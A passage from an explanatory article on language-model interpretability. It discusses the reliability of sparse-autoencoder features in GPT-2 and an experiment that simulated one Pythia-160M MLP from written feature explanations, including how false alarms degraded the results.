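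Most of what the MLPs compute remains unexplained. Circuit analyses usually identify an MLP without explaining its neurons, and only about 4% of neurons recur across models trained from different random seeds. Cross-layer transcoders cover every MLP, but they leave 20–30% of the variance unexplained, and accounting for the rest doesn't establish what the features mean.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests how reliably features in GPT-2's TopK SAEs fire when they should. A small change can push a feature below the cutoff and switch it off. In larger dictionaries, common features stayed reliable, but rare ones became less so. Many features were close to the cutoff in all three layers tested (2, 8 and 10). A change to the training raised the reliability of rare features in layer 10 by 5.2 percentage points, so part of the problem is fixable. Until it is fixed, a feature's failure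 to fire on unusual text is weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

### Running a model from descriptions alone

None of the replacement tests above depends on the written labels. A stricter test would have someone predict each feature's activation from its label, then run the model with the predicted values.

Nobody seems to have tried this on GPT-2 small. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports an attempt on one MLP of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 32,768 features, each with a written explanation. A language model then predicted a feature's strength from its explanation and some text, without seeing the real activations. These predictions replaced the real strengths in Pythia-160M.

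When every feature was simulated, the loss matched that of a Pythia snapshot from 10–15% of the way through training. Setting the MLP's output to zero gave a similar loss, so a simulator that ignored the explanations and always predicted that every feature was off would have done almost as well.

False alarms are a large part of the difficulty. Suppose 32 of the 32,768 features should be active on a token, and the simulator activates all of them but also wrongly activates 1% of the rest. The model then receives about 327 wrong features along with the 32 right ones. An explanation that seems accurate to a reader can still produce far too many false alarms.

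The researchers limited the damage by adjusting the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be. Without this step, the model was hardly better than an untrained one. When they matched the adjustment to the features' real activation frequencies and strengths, the model performed better than it did with the MLP zeroed, but those values come from the model, not the explanations. High-scoring explanations produced fewer false alarms and misses, so better labels should help.

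The experiment covered one of Pythia-160M's twelve MLPs and none of its attention heads. The nearest equivalent for GPT-2 small's heads is the set of Python programs, which replace only the attention patterns.
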